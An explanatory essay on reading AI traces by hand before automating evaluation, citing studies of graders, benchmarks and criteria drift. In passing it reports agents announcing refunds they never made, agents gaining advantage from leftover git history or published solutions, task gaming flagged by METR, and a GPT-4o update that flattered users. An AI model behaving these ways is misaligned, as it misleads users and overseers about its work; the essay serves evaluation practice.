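# Reading AI outputs by hand before automating their evaluation

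## What are manual review and automated evaluation, and what is each good for?

In manual review, people read what an AI system did and judge it. In automated evaluation, a program or another AI model does the judging, and it can get through thousands of outputs while a person reads a few dozen. Teams that build products on language models can use either or both, and common advice is to read outputs by hand before automating.

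Suppose a shop uses a language model as its support agent and gives it access to the order database and the payment system. A customer asks for a refund. The agent apologises and writes, "Your refund is on its way." But it never called the payment system, and the database has no record of a refund. The reply would still pass if the shop scored it for politeness.

Failures of this kind are common, at least in simulation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks graded by comparing the final state of a simulated company's database with the state the task calls for. In one example, an airline agent reported a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Runs that ended with a false announcement of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail, and 3% in telecom, where the simulated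 customer could check the result.

### The basic terms

An evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an AI system an input and judges what the system does with it. The trace, sometimes called a "transcript" or "trajectory", is the full record of one run, including the messages, tool calls and tool results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The shop's politeness score covers only one message in the trace, while the fault is in the outcome.

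A reviewer is a person who reads traces and judges them. A label is the verdict a reviewer records on one trace, normally pass or fail. A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, such as "announces a refund that it has not made", described closely enough that someone else would recognise it. Reversing a failure mode gives a criterion, which is a condition that a good output must meet. In this example, the criterion is that the agent announces a refund only after the payment system has confirmed it. A rubric is a written set of criteria. A grader is whatever assigns the verdict, which can be code, a person, or a language model acting as judge.

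The advice to read first concerns evaluations of one product, which have little to do with the public benchmarks that accompany each new model. *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's collection of answers to questions from their course, illustrates the difference with an agent that cancels orders. Its evaluation might check that the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, gives little information about either, because the benchmark doesn't test the agent on the shop's systems. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) also distinguishes "frontier evals" of models from "contextual evals" of a product or workflow. Similarly, Advani's percentages show that false announcements are worth looking for, but they can't be used to work out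 how many a particular shop has.

### Three kinds of grader

People were the first graders of machine-written text and remain the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Researchers therefore turned to formulas that score a text against a reference answer. These worked badly for open-ended writing, where many different answers are good. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers then began using language models as judges, which can follow a rubric in plain language and apply it to any number of outputs. Anthropic's guide compares the three kinds of grader as follows.

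| Grader | Cost | Good at | Weak at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Cheap and fast, with the same verdict every time | Exact conditions: a record exists, a test passes, a tool call has the right amount | Valid outputs in a form nobody expected; matters of nuance |
| Judge (a language model) | Dearer than code; needs calibration against human graders | Open-ended outputs and nuance, at scale | Verdicts can vary from run to run |
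| Person | Expensive and slow; often needs an expert | The "gold standard", and the yardstick for judges | Large volumes |

The same guide sketches an evaluation that uses both code and a judge to test a refund agent. The judge checks for empathy, a clear explanation and an answer grounded in the refund policy. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the database lists the refund as processed. The reply in the opening case would do well on empathy but fail the database check.

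*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what such graders catch and miss on a simulated refund desk. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 copies of correct runs with one planted fault each. There were six kinds of fault, with 50 copies for each kind. Eight coded rules raised no false alarms and caught every fault of four kinds, including refunds of the wrong amount and refunds without the required eligibility check. They caught none of the faults of the other two kinds. No rule covered an agent that looked up the order twice and skipped the refund policy, and none checked the reply, so the rules also missed invented promises to the customer.

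Mohammadi then gave a small language model only the customer's request and the final reply. This judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged runs with these faults exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. A stronger model would not help with these faults, because it would see the same request and reply in both cases. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the invented promises. Mohammadi had added four such sentences to replies, and the model flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. That weakness may well be specific to small models.

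Code can also fail by being too strict. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required a fixed order of tool calls. On the scripted runs, it caught all fifty skipped-policy faults without a false alarm, but when a real agent worked the desk, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Anthropic warns against this sort of check because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, and prefers to grade the result. But grading only the result can miss the refund issued without an eligibility check, because the amount can be right even though the agent skipped a required step.

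It is less clear how well a judge detects a false announcement of success when it can see the tool calls. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each, and even added the full task specification. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. Confident closing language raised the judges' scores for completion regardless of what had happened in the database. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), however, reports that its judge could generally identify such cases, for example an email that mentioned an attached handbook when the tool call contained no attachment.

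The two findings may be compatible. A single tool call can reveal a missing attachment, whereas Advani's labelling rule covers any failed run that ends with a claim of success, which can include a real refund of the wrong amount. Advani's judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also much less capable than the models of late 2026. You et al. describe a more basic remedy: letting the judge query the database or repeat a step itself before it decides. For the missing refund, a few lines of code would do the same job more cheaply, provided that somebody knows to check for this failure.

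### Reading without a fixed question

Manual review is supposed to supply that knowledge. The reader opens a trace with no set question and notes whatever is wrong with it. A person can also work as a grader, applying a rubric and recording a verdict, but Anthropic's guide lists that activity separately. According to the guide, reading transcripts builds intuition for failure modes, catches subtle problems that automated checks miss, and helps calibrate what "good" looks like. The drawbacks it lists are the time reading takes, uneven coverage, reviewer fatigue, differences between reviewers, and results that are seldom clear numbers.

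Automated evaluations have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A team can run them on every code change, across thousands of tasks, without exposing customers to mistakes. But they take work to build and maintain, and according to the guide, they can create false confidence when they do not match real use. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. The guide's lists and Husain's anecdote both rest on experience, and neither source measures how much reading outputs by hand adds.

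*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents in live or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used model judges and 42% used coded rules. In a separate set of twenty interviews, every team that used a model judge also used human review. Some sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. Much of this checking, though, consists of an expert or user approving an output before it takes effect, which is a safeguard but doesn't necessarily teach the team how its system fails.

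### The advice and its origins

The advice is to read outputs, name and count the failures, automate some of the checks, test the automation against people, and then read again. At the shop, someone who knows the refund business would read several dozen traces and write down what went wrong. They would group the notes, perhaps with one group for "announces a refund that it has not made", and count each group to see which matter most. The team would make quick repairs where those are enough and write a coded check or a judge for the failures that persist. Before relying on a judge, they would compare its verdicts with the reviewer's labels. Later they would read fresh traces, because the product and its users will have changed. OpenAI similarly advises businesses to review 50 to 100 outputs of an early version, draw up a taxonomy of errors with their frequencies, and have experts regularly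 audit any model that does the grading.

Husain describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for apartment letting, worked this way. Notes on the assistant's conversations showed that three groups of failures accounted for over 60% of all problems. One group was errors in handling dates. After the team built tests for date handling and worked on the fault, the success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain advised the company as a consultant, and there was no comparison team that skipped the reading.

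The reading step comes from social science. Researchers who study interviews and field notes use coding, which the textbook chapter *Qualitative Data Analysis* describes as sorting similar pieces of text by theme. In open coding, they draw the categories from the material instead of preparing them beforehand. *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) describes this as the first step of qualitative analysis. Open coding is closely tied to grounded theory, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967 and which Pan and colleagues used on their own interviews.

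The counting step also comes from machine learning, where it was called "error analysis" before language-model products existed. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a textbook draft from 2018, imagines a cat detector that is right 90% of the time and sometimes mistakes dogs for cats. An engineer wants to spend a month on the dog problem. Ng's advice is to look at 100 misclassified pictures first, which takes under two hours. If 5% of them are dogs, a perfect fix would raise accuracy only from 90% to 90.5%; if half are dogs, accuracy could reach 95%. Ng expects the engineer to find new categories of error, such as pictures with an Instagram filter, and says that the aim is to "build your intuition" about where to work. The engineer has an advantage over the shop because every picture comes with a correct answer, so the errors are known in advance, while a reviewer of support conversations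 has to decide what counts as an error while reading.

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar combined the two traditions into a routine that can be taught. In *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, Husain (2024) described an early form of it at Rechat, a company with an assistant for estate agents. The two have since taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Husain presents little of the routine as new, and the slides of *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* match each step to an older practice: reading outputs to exploratory data analysis, checking a judge to model evaluation, and monitoring to maintaining any machine-learning system in production.

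The advice is that teams should read outputs before writing checks, and that automation should extend reviewers' judgement to more outputs, never replace it. A team could accept either claim without the other. For example, a team that writes its checks from a specification and then has experts audit them every month rejects the first claim but accepts the second. A team that reads a hundred traces, builds its judges and never looks at a trace again accepts only the first.

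The main guides disagree about whether manual review or automated evaluation should come first. Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes evaluations for abilities that its agent does not yet have. It argues that this forces people to define success, which two engineers can understand differently after reading the same specification. Husain and Shankar say "Generally no" to this approach, except for constraints that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor. They argue that nobody can foresee how a language model will fail, and that people's criteria change as they grade, an effect known as criteria drift. The guides agree more about the role of each method. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it. But its guide also says that occasional human review is enough once a grading system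 is robust, while Husain wrote in 2024 that "you can never stop looking at data", though the samples may shrink.

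## What does reading traces reveal that scores hide?

Anthropic supports its advice to read transcripts with several cases of misleading scores, and other organisations have published similar cases. The fault was sometimes in the grader, sometimes in the task or test environment, and sometimes in the choice of what to measure.

### Faulty graders

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from the paper's code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the benchmark, including a grader that had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the grading repaired and a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), the same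 model scored 95%.

Anthropic's guide reports these two changes together. The benchmark's team separated them in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing the team's scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%, before anyone changed the grading. The team then read the model's answers to eight tasks that the grader had marked wrong, judged all eight correct, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. Those corrections added 17 points, bringing the score to 95%. The team isn't sure why the scaffold made such a difference. An older model, Opus 4.1, scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code than with the team's scaffold.

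Some of the wrongly failed answers were rejected because of how the benchmark set its margin of error. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and used the results to set a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should fall. For three results with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula gives *m* ± 4.97*s*. This leaves a reasonable margin for code with some randomness in it. But if the code produces exactly the same number each time, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so a tiny difference in a late decimal place counts as an error.

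This was hard to notice at first, because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. Opus 4.5 scored high enough to expose the edge cases, and it often solved a task by a correct method that the designers had not expected. The team thinks automated grading was good enough for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, but that the last 20% needed people. But each change to the grading makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

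Model judges can also give good answers low scores. Mo, Quan and colleagues (*Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, 2026) trained a small model to read vehicle warranty claims and propose the repair. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each proposal with the repair on record and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.8 meant a strong match with only minor omissions. Of 1,500 test cases, 81 scored below 0.8, and people read all 81.

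| What the readers found | Cases | Repair on record | Model's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 19 | Replace tyre, with the reasons | Replace tyre |
| Different level of detail | 16 | Replace panoramic roof track and shade | Replace sunroof assembly |
| Missing repair | 17 | Replace heater hose and engine | Replace engine |
| Wrong action on the right part | 6 | Reseal timing cover | Replace timing cover |
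| Wrong part | 23 | Replace oil filter adapter | Replace oil cooler |

The 19 cases in the first row were not errors. The 16 in the second row are arguable, but Mo and colleagues count them as a real loss of detail because the cost of parts and labour depends on that detail. The other 46, or 57% of the outputs the judge had marked down, were clear errors.

While inspecting errors, the researchers also found that some of the records were poor references. A field that should hold the repair might hold an adjuster's note or an incomplete diagnosis instead, so they built a subset of claims with clean records. On a set of 200 hand-scored claims, 81.5% of the model's proposals scored at least 0.8, compared with 92.0% on the clean subset.

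The 81.5% also suggests that the judge was too lenient, which reading only the low scores could not reveal. The judge had given 94.6% of the 1,500 proposals a score of at least 0.8, leaving only 81 below that line. If the two sets of claims are comparable, people would have put about 280 there. Bad records probably explain part of the difference, but the judge may still have passed a couple of hundred doubtful proposals.

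### Faulty tasks

Sometimes a grader works as its designers intended but doesn't match the instructions given to the agent. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had several such tasks in the benchmark behind its "time horizon" estimates. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to Anthropic, the tasks told the agent to optimise until it reached a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score. If the stated score was 90, an agent that stopped there would fail, while one that ignored the target and continued to 93 would pass. This mismatch lowered the scores of models that followed the instructions, including Claude, relative to models that did not.

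The guide gives a similar example from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks that agents do on the command line. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, an agent can fail even if its script is correct. Anthropic recommends treating a score of zero over many attempts as a likely sign of a broken task. That rule would not catch METR's threshold fault, because some models passed.

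METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR revised its whole set of tasks in January 2026, removing 15 of the 170 and updating 53. It generally removed or updated a task because the description was confusing, the task was easy to game, or the scoring contained errors.

A third example from Anthropic is harder to classify. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned. The evaluation recorded a failure. Anthropic calls the solution better for the user, which seems right, but the airline might not want its agent to look for loopholes in its rules. Reading the trace shows that the agent understood the policy very well. Until somebody read it, nobody knew there was a decision to make about whether this should count as a pass. That decision belongs to whoever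 is responsible for the policy.

### Faulty test environments

An evaluation also depends on the harness, the software that runs the agent and supplies its files, databases and tools. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points on an evaluation of an AI data analyst. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra opened the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. These clauses happened to avoid a defect in the harness, and much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra repaired it.

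The story is second-hand, and Arize sells tools for inspecting traces. Arize does not describe the defect or say how large the remaining gain was. A harness that failed on large query results would produce this pattern. The nine-point difference in pass rate between the two models was real, but it would have been a mistake to attribute it to better data analysis.

An agent can also find the answer in its environment. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a log of changes to the code) left by earlier attempts. The guide's remedy is to start every attempt from a clean environment. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a study of coding agents, had a similar problem. Its tasks came from open-source projects, and in several runs the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, checked every other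 run on the same tasks, and found a few more cases.

As on Mohammadi's refund desk, the evidence was in the steps and not in the final answers.

### Scores that cover only part of quality

A grader, task and environment can all work as designed and still leave out something people care about. In a 2025 study of this problem, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of runs, the agent's code passed all the relevant tests, which the projects' developers had written for their own solutions. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the project could accept as it stood.

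Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests, so the evidence on passing code is limited. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One didn't correctly implement the main function despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each submission, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. The repair times were rough estimates by people who had not written the original code.

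A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They worked on three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source software and grades solutions by running tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

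The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ, or change their minds, about what is good enough. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

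Poor style was a common reason for rejection, but some changes broke other code or did not solve the problem. The opposite error, where tests reject a valid solution, was rare. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found this error for only one problem. In CORE-Bench, by contrast, all the errors people found came from grading that was too strict. One likely reason for the difference is that people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that would reject valid fixes.

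The study shows that a 60% score on such a benchmark does not mean that 60% of the code is ready to use. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that more recent models might give different results.

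In the best-known case of this kind, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a model update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users who received the update with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before its release had said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it,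 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

However, none of the testers named sycophancy as the fault, although it was a known risk inside the company, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, so it was weighing a vague unease against several favourable numbers. The users in the A/B test were people too, so the case is not simply one of people against machines.

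Their ratings were probably a poor check on this fault. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the fault to a combination of training changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so if users tend to reward agreement, that would have influenced both the training and the test.

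After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release on testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good. Informal testing had given a warning, and public use had then made the fault clear, before OpenAI added an automated check.

### How often do scores mislead?

Most of these cases were published because reading the transcripts revealed a problem. A team that reads 200 transcripts and finds that its score was sound has little to write about. The published cases therefore show that scores can mislead, even at organisations that specialise in evaluation, but not how often. The same few cases could have appeared whether one evaluation in three had a serious fault or one in three hundred.

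METR's 2026 study is more useful here because it reports a rate. METR recruited maintainers by contacting them unprompted, and it reviewed every change in its sample that came from the five models and passed the tests, whether or not the change looked suspicious. This kept a selection of striking examples from skewing the rate. But the rate applies to only three projects and one demanding definition of quality. Mature open-source projects have strict standards for style and documentation, and someone who only needs a working prototype would reject fewer of the same changes.

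There is some evidence that many small faults can leave an overall result roughly intact. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks, removing or redefining 55 of the original 170, about a third, but the new time-horizon estimates fell mostly within the old confidence intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because those intervals were very wide. The old estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also added 73 tasks and changed its testing software at the same time, so the effect of the repairs alone can't be determined from these figures.

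What people find depends heavily on which outputs they read. The CORE-Bench team and Mo and colleagues read outputs that had scored badly and found graders that were too strict. METR's maintainers mostly read code that had passed and found tests that were too lenient. The CORE-Bench post also mentions that TauBench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, was too lenient because it counted empty responses as successes, but the post doesn't describe any check of the answers that CORE-Bench itself had accepted from Opus 4.5. If a developer reads only its own model's failures, every correction it finds will raise the score. Buleandra's case is valuable partly because Buleandra checked a score that was already favorable.

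Reading traces routinely would give a better idea of how often scores are misleading than occasional investigations do. METR already does some of this, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs, six for each task. Models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the task. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores before METR publishes a result. The whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks, although the runs should in theory take about a day. If METR published how many scores the reviewers change for each model, readers could estimate how often gaming makes a score misleading. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would help show how much gaming the flagging misses.

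It is also unclear how many of these faults could be found only by reading outputs. Someone could have found METR's threshold error by comparing the instructions with the grading code. A test of the harness might have exposed the defect behind the LIMIT clauses. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have written an evaluation for it before any tester felt uneasy. The unexpected solutions on CORE-Bench are better evidence for the value of reading, because the benchmark's team says many of its grading bugs were hard to anticipate before strong agents attempted the tasks.

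## Can the criteria be written before anyone has seen the outputs?

Some criteria can be written in advance. The shop with the refund agent knows, without reading any traces, that a refund must go to the right customer. Other criteria are harder to state. The shop may want its agent to "explain the refund clearly", then discover from the first few replies that nobody had decided whether a clear explanation includes the date the money will arrive.

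The argument for reading outputs first is that people need criteria to grade an output, but they also discover their criteria by grading, because real outputs include cases that the written criteria don't settle. If this is right, a team that writes its checks from a specification may automate criteria that its own reviewers would change after an hour of reading outputs. The usual evidence for this argument is one small study.

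### The EvalGen study

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks. Developers can also grade a few outputs before they see any criteria.

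Nine practitioners who had built language-model products tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The sample task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt to the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included an instruction not to extract hashtags. Seven participants started from criteria, and two started by grading outputs.

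Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of criteria drift in the same five people. Participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

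The rule about hashtags also caused trouble, although it was in the prompt from the start. One participant thought the model should not list "Nike" if the tweet contained "#Nike". Another accepted "Nike" as long as the hash sign was gone. A third, unsure how to apply the rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." EvalGen gave the first two participants the same check, which looked for the hash character and so matched only the second participant's grades. More grading would not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check used the same interpretation of the rule.

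At the end, participants rated how well the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. There is little evidence for this in the ratings, since the five people whose criteria drifted gave an average of 4.0 and the other four gave 3.5, but the groups are too small to settle the matter. The tool may also have lowered the ratings, because participants who thought of a new criterion while grading had to finish the process and start again before they could add it.

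The researchers conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They also doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, since people were adapting them to the outputs they saw and new outputs would prompt new changes. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. The comparison is plausible, but a 40-minute session can't show whether criteria would settle after a week.

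The same study also contains evidence that many criteria can be written in advance. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions, based on the prompt alone, reflected the criteria they wanted. They typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. One participant, at first annoyed to receive seven suggestions, deleted a few and found nothing missing. But one of the two who graded outputs first said that the prompt alone would not have given them all the rules, and a participant who hadn't thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples.

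*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve practitioners who used a model to score things like essays, CVs and patient records. They also worked out their criteria gradually as they looked at the model's scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The participants were different from those in the earlier study, but the research group was not independent, because Shreya Shankar is an author on both papers. She is also an author of *AI Evals*, which gives the advice that the papers support.

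### Criteria chosen by people and by a program

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen, without the nine participants, to SPADE, a fully automatic system that generates criteria and checks without asking anyone which criteria matter. One task was to extract information from 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients without revealing personal details. The other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output to establish which were bad.

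| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Share of bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Share of good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

On the product descriptions, the human-chosen criteria led to fewer than half as many checks as SPADE produced, and those checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs, compared with 24 for SPADE. Some of SPADE's checks were unrealistic. One was a Python function that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used a judge to check that the description stayed positive. On the medical task, the human-chosen criteria led to two fewer checks but caught no more bad outputs. SPADE had added a check for neutral tone, for instance, which the researchers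 hadn't thought worth including.

EvalGen did this with only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE received all the grades. But neither set of product checks was good enough to use unattended, since each wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. The comparison also covers only two tasks and used models that are now several generations old.

It is also weak evidence for reading first. The "human input" came from the researchers, who chose criteria such as a word limit, no links, Markdown format and no personal information. Any of these could have come from a written specification. The two systems also selected their checks in different ways, so the choice of criteria may not explain the whole difference. The result suggests that a person should decide which criteria matter. The researchers would have needed a group that chose criteria without seeing any outputs to find out whether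 that person should read some first.

### What experts know beforehand

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026). They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked through three scenarios, such as a request for weight-loss advice or a student stuck on an equation. They first read only the prompt and wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three answers from different models and revised or added to their criteria. Five models went through the same two steps.

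The experts wrote much of their most specific material before they saw any answers. Dietitians set limits for added sugar and minimums for protein, worked out acceptable calorie deficits, and listed diets that an answer should not recommend. Teachers named the solution strategies that a hint should mention. None of this was in the prompts. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow and use the answer, and asked for plain language, clear headings and food within their budget, among other things.

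Reading the answers still changed the lists considerably. The averages that Szymanski and colleagues give for each theme add up to about 22 criteria per dietitian before reading and about 26 added or revised afterwards. The largest shift was towards presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria beforehand about whether the answer was understandable, but averaged 4.2 each after reading. Most of the later criteria still concerned nutrition. When one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added both to the diets to exclude. Concern about unsuitable diets was there from the start, but the dietitian named these two only after seeing them in an answer.

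The study therefore confirms that criteria change, but its design probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers asked everyone to refine or add to their list and gave them about 15 more minutes per scenario. A dietitian who spent those 15 minutes rereading the prompt might also have thought of new criteria. The EvalGen study also lacked a comparison group that reconsidered its criteria without grading.

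*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that people can write useful criteria from the request alone. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 1,147 tasks without seeing the answers, so that the answers would not influence the criteria. They could still include requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Judges then had to pick the better of two answers, in pairs that the researchers had selected to be difficult. The best judges chose correctly about 58% of the time with criteria written by models and about 85% of the time with the human criteria.

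This shows that people who haven't seen the outputs can write much better criteria than the models tested, but reading the outputs might still have improved their criteria. The annotators also wrote a separate list for every request, while a product team needs criteria that work for thousands of requests it hasn't seen.

### Criteria that excuse the faults

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria first because they worry that people who read outputs first will tailor their standards to those outputs. After reading, all three groups wrote criteria that described features of the answers they had seen. For example, after an answer opened by calling a cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. Another expert asked for a bulleted list of foods. The researchers compare this to overfitting in machine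 learning, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones.

The proper-noun criterion in the EvalGen study could be a case of this. The two participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict for messy tweets, or they may have seen that the model often broke the rule and lowered the standard to suit it. The change in wording fits both explanations, and nobody checked which version served users better.

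Suppose nearly every reply from the refund desk says the money will arrive "soon". A reviewer who has read forty of them may stop noticing that customers don't get a date. If the reviewer then writes a criterion requiring "a reassuring statement about timing", every future reply that says only "soon" will pass. A new criterion can also be too strict. If it requires a bulleted list because one good answer had one, an equally good answer in prose will fail.

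The models in Szymanski and colleagues' study were especially prone to basing criteria on the outputs they were shown. People often added criteria because something was wrong or missing, but the models mostly described what was already there. After reading the nutrition answers, one model wrote a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term altogether. For a student who needed a hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. An automatic process that takes its criteria from outputs in this way can end up treating what the system already tends to do as the standard for a good answer.

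These were models from 2024 with deliberately simple instructions, and the result depends on how one asks. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) told a model to turn the differences between two answers to the same question into new criteria. They added these criteria to lists that people had written in advance, and used the combined lists to train another model. This improved the model by up to 8% over training with the fixed lists alone. The result is also evidence that lists written in advance leave things out. In their example, a criterion about testing for carbon dioxide gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, even if it also includes an irrelevant fact about solubility.

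However, comparing two answers misses any fault they share, because there is no difference to turn into a criterion. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a similar method for training research agents, even instructs the model to leave out criteria that apply equally to all the answers. That is sensible in training, where the aim is to tell better answers from worse ones. But if every one of the shop's replies announced a refund that the agent had not made, this rule would exclude the most important finding.

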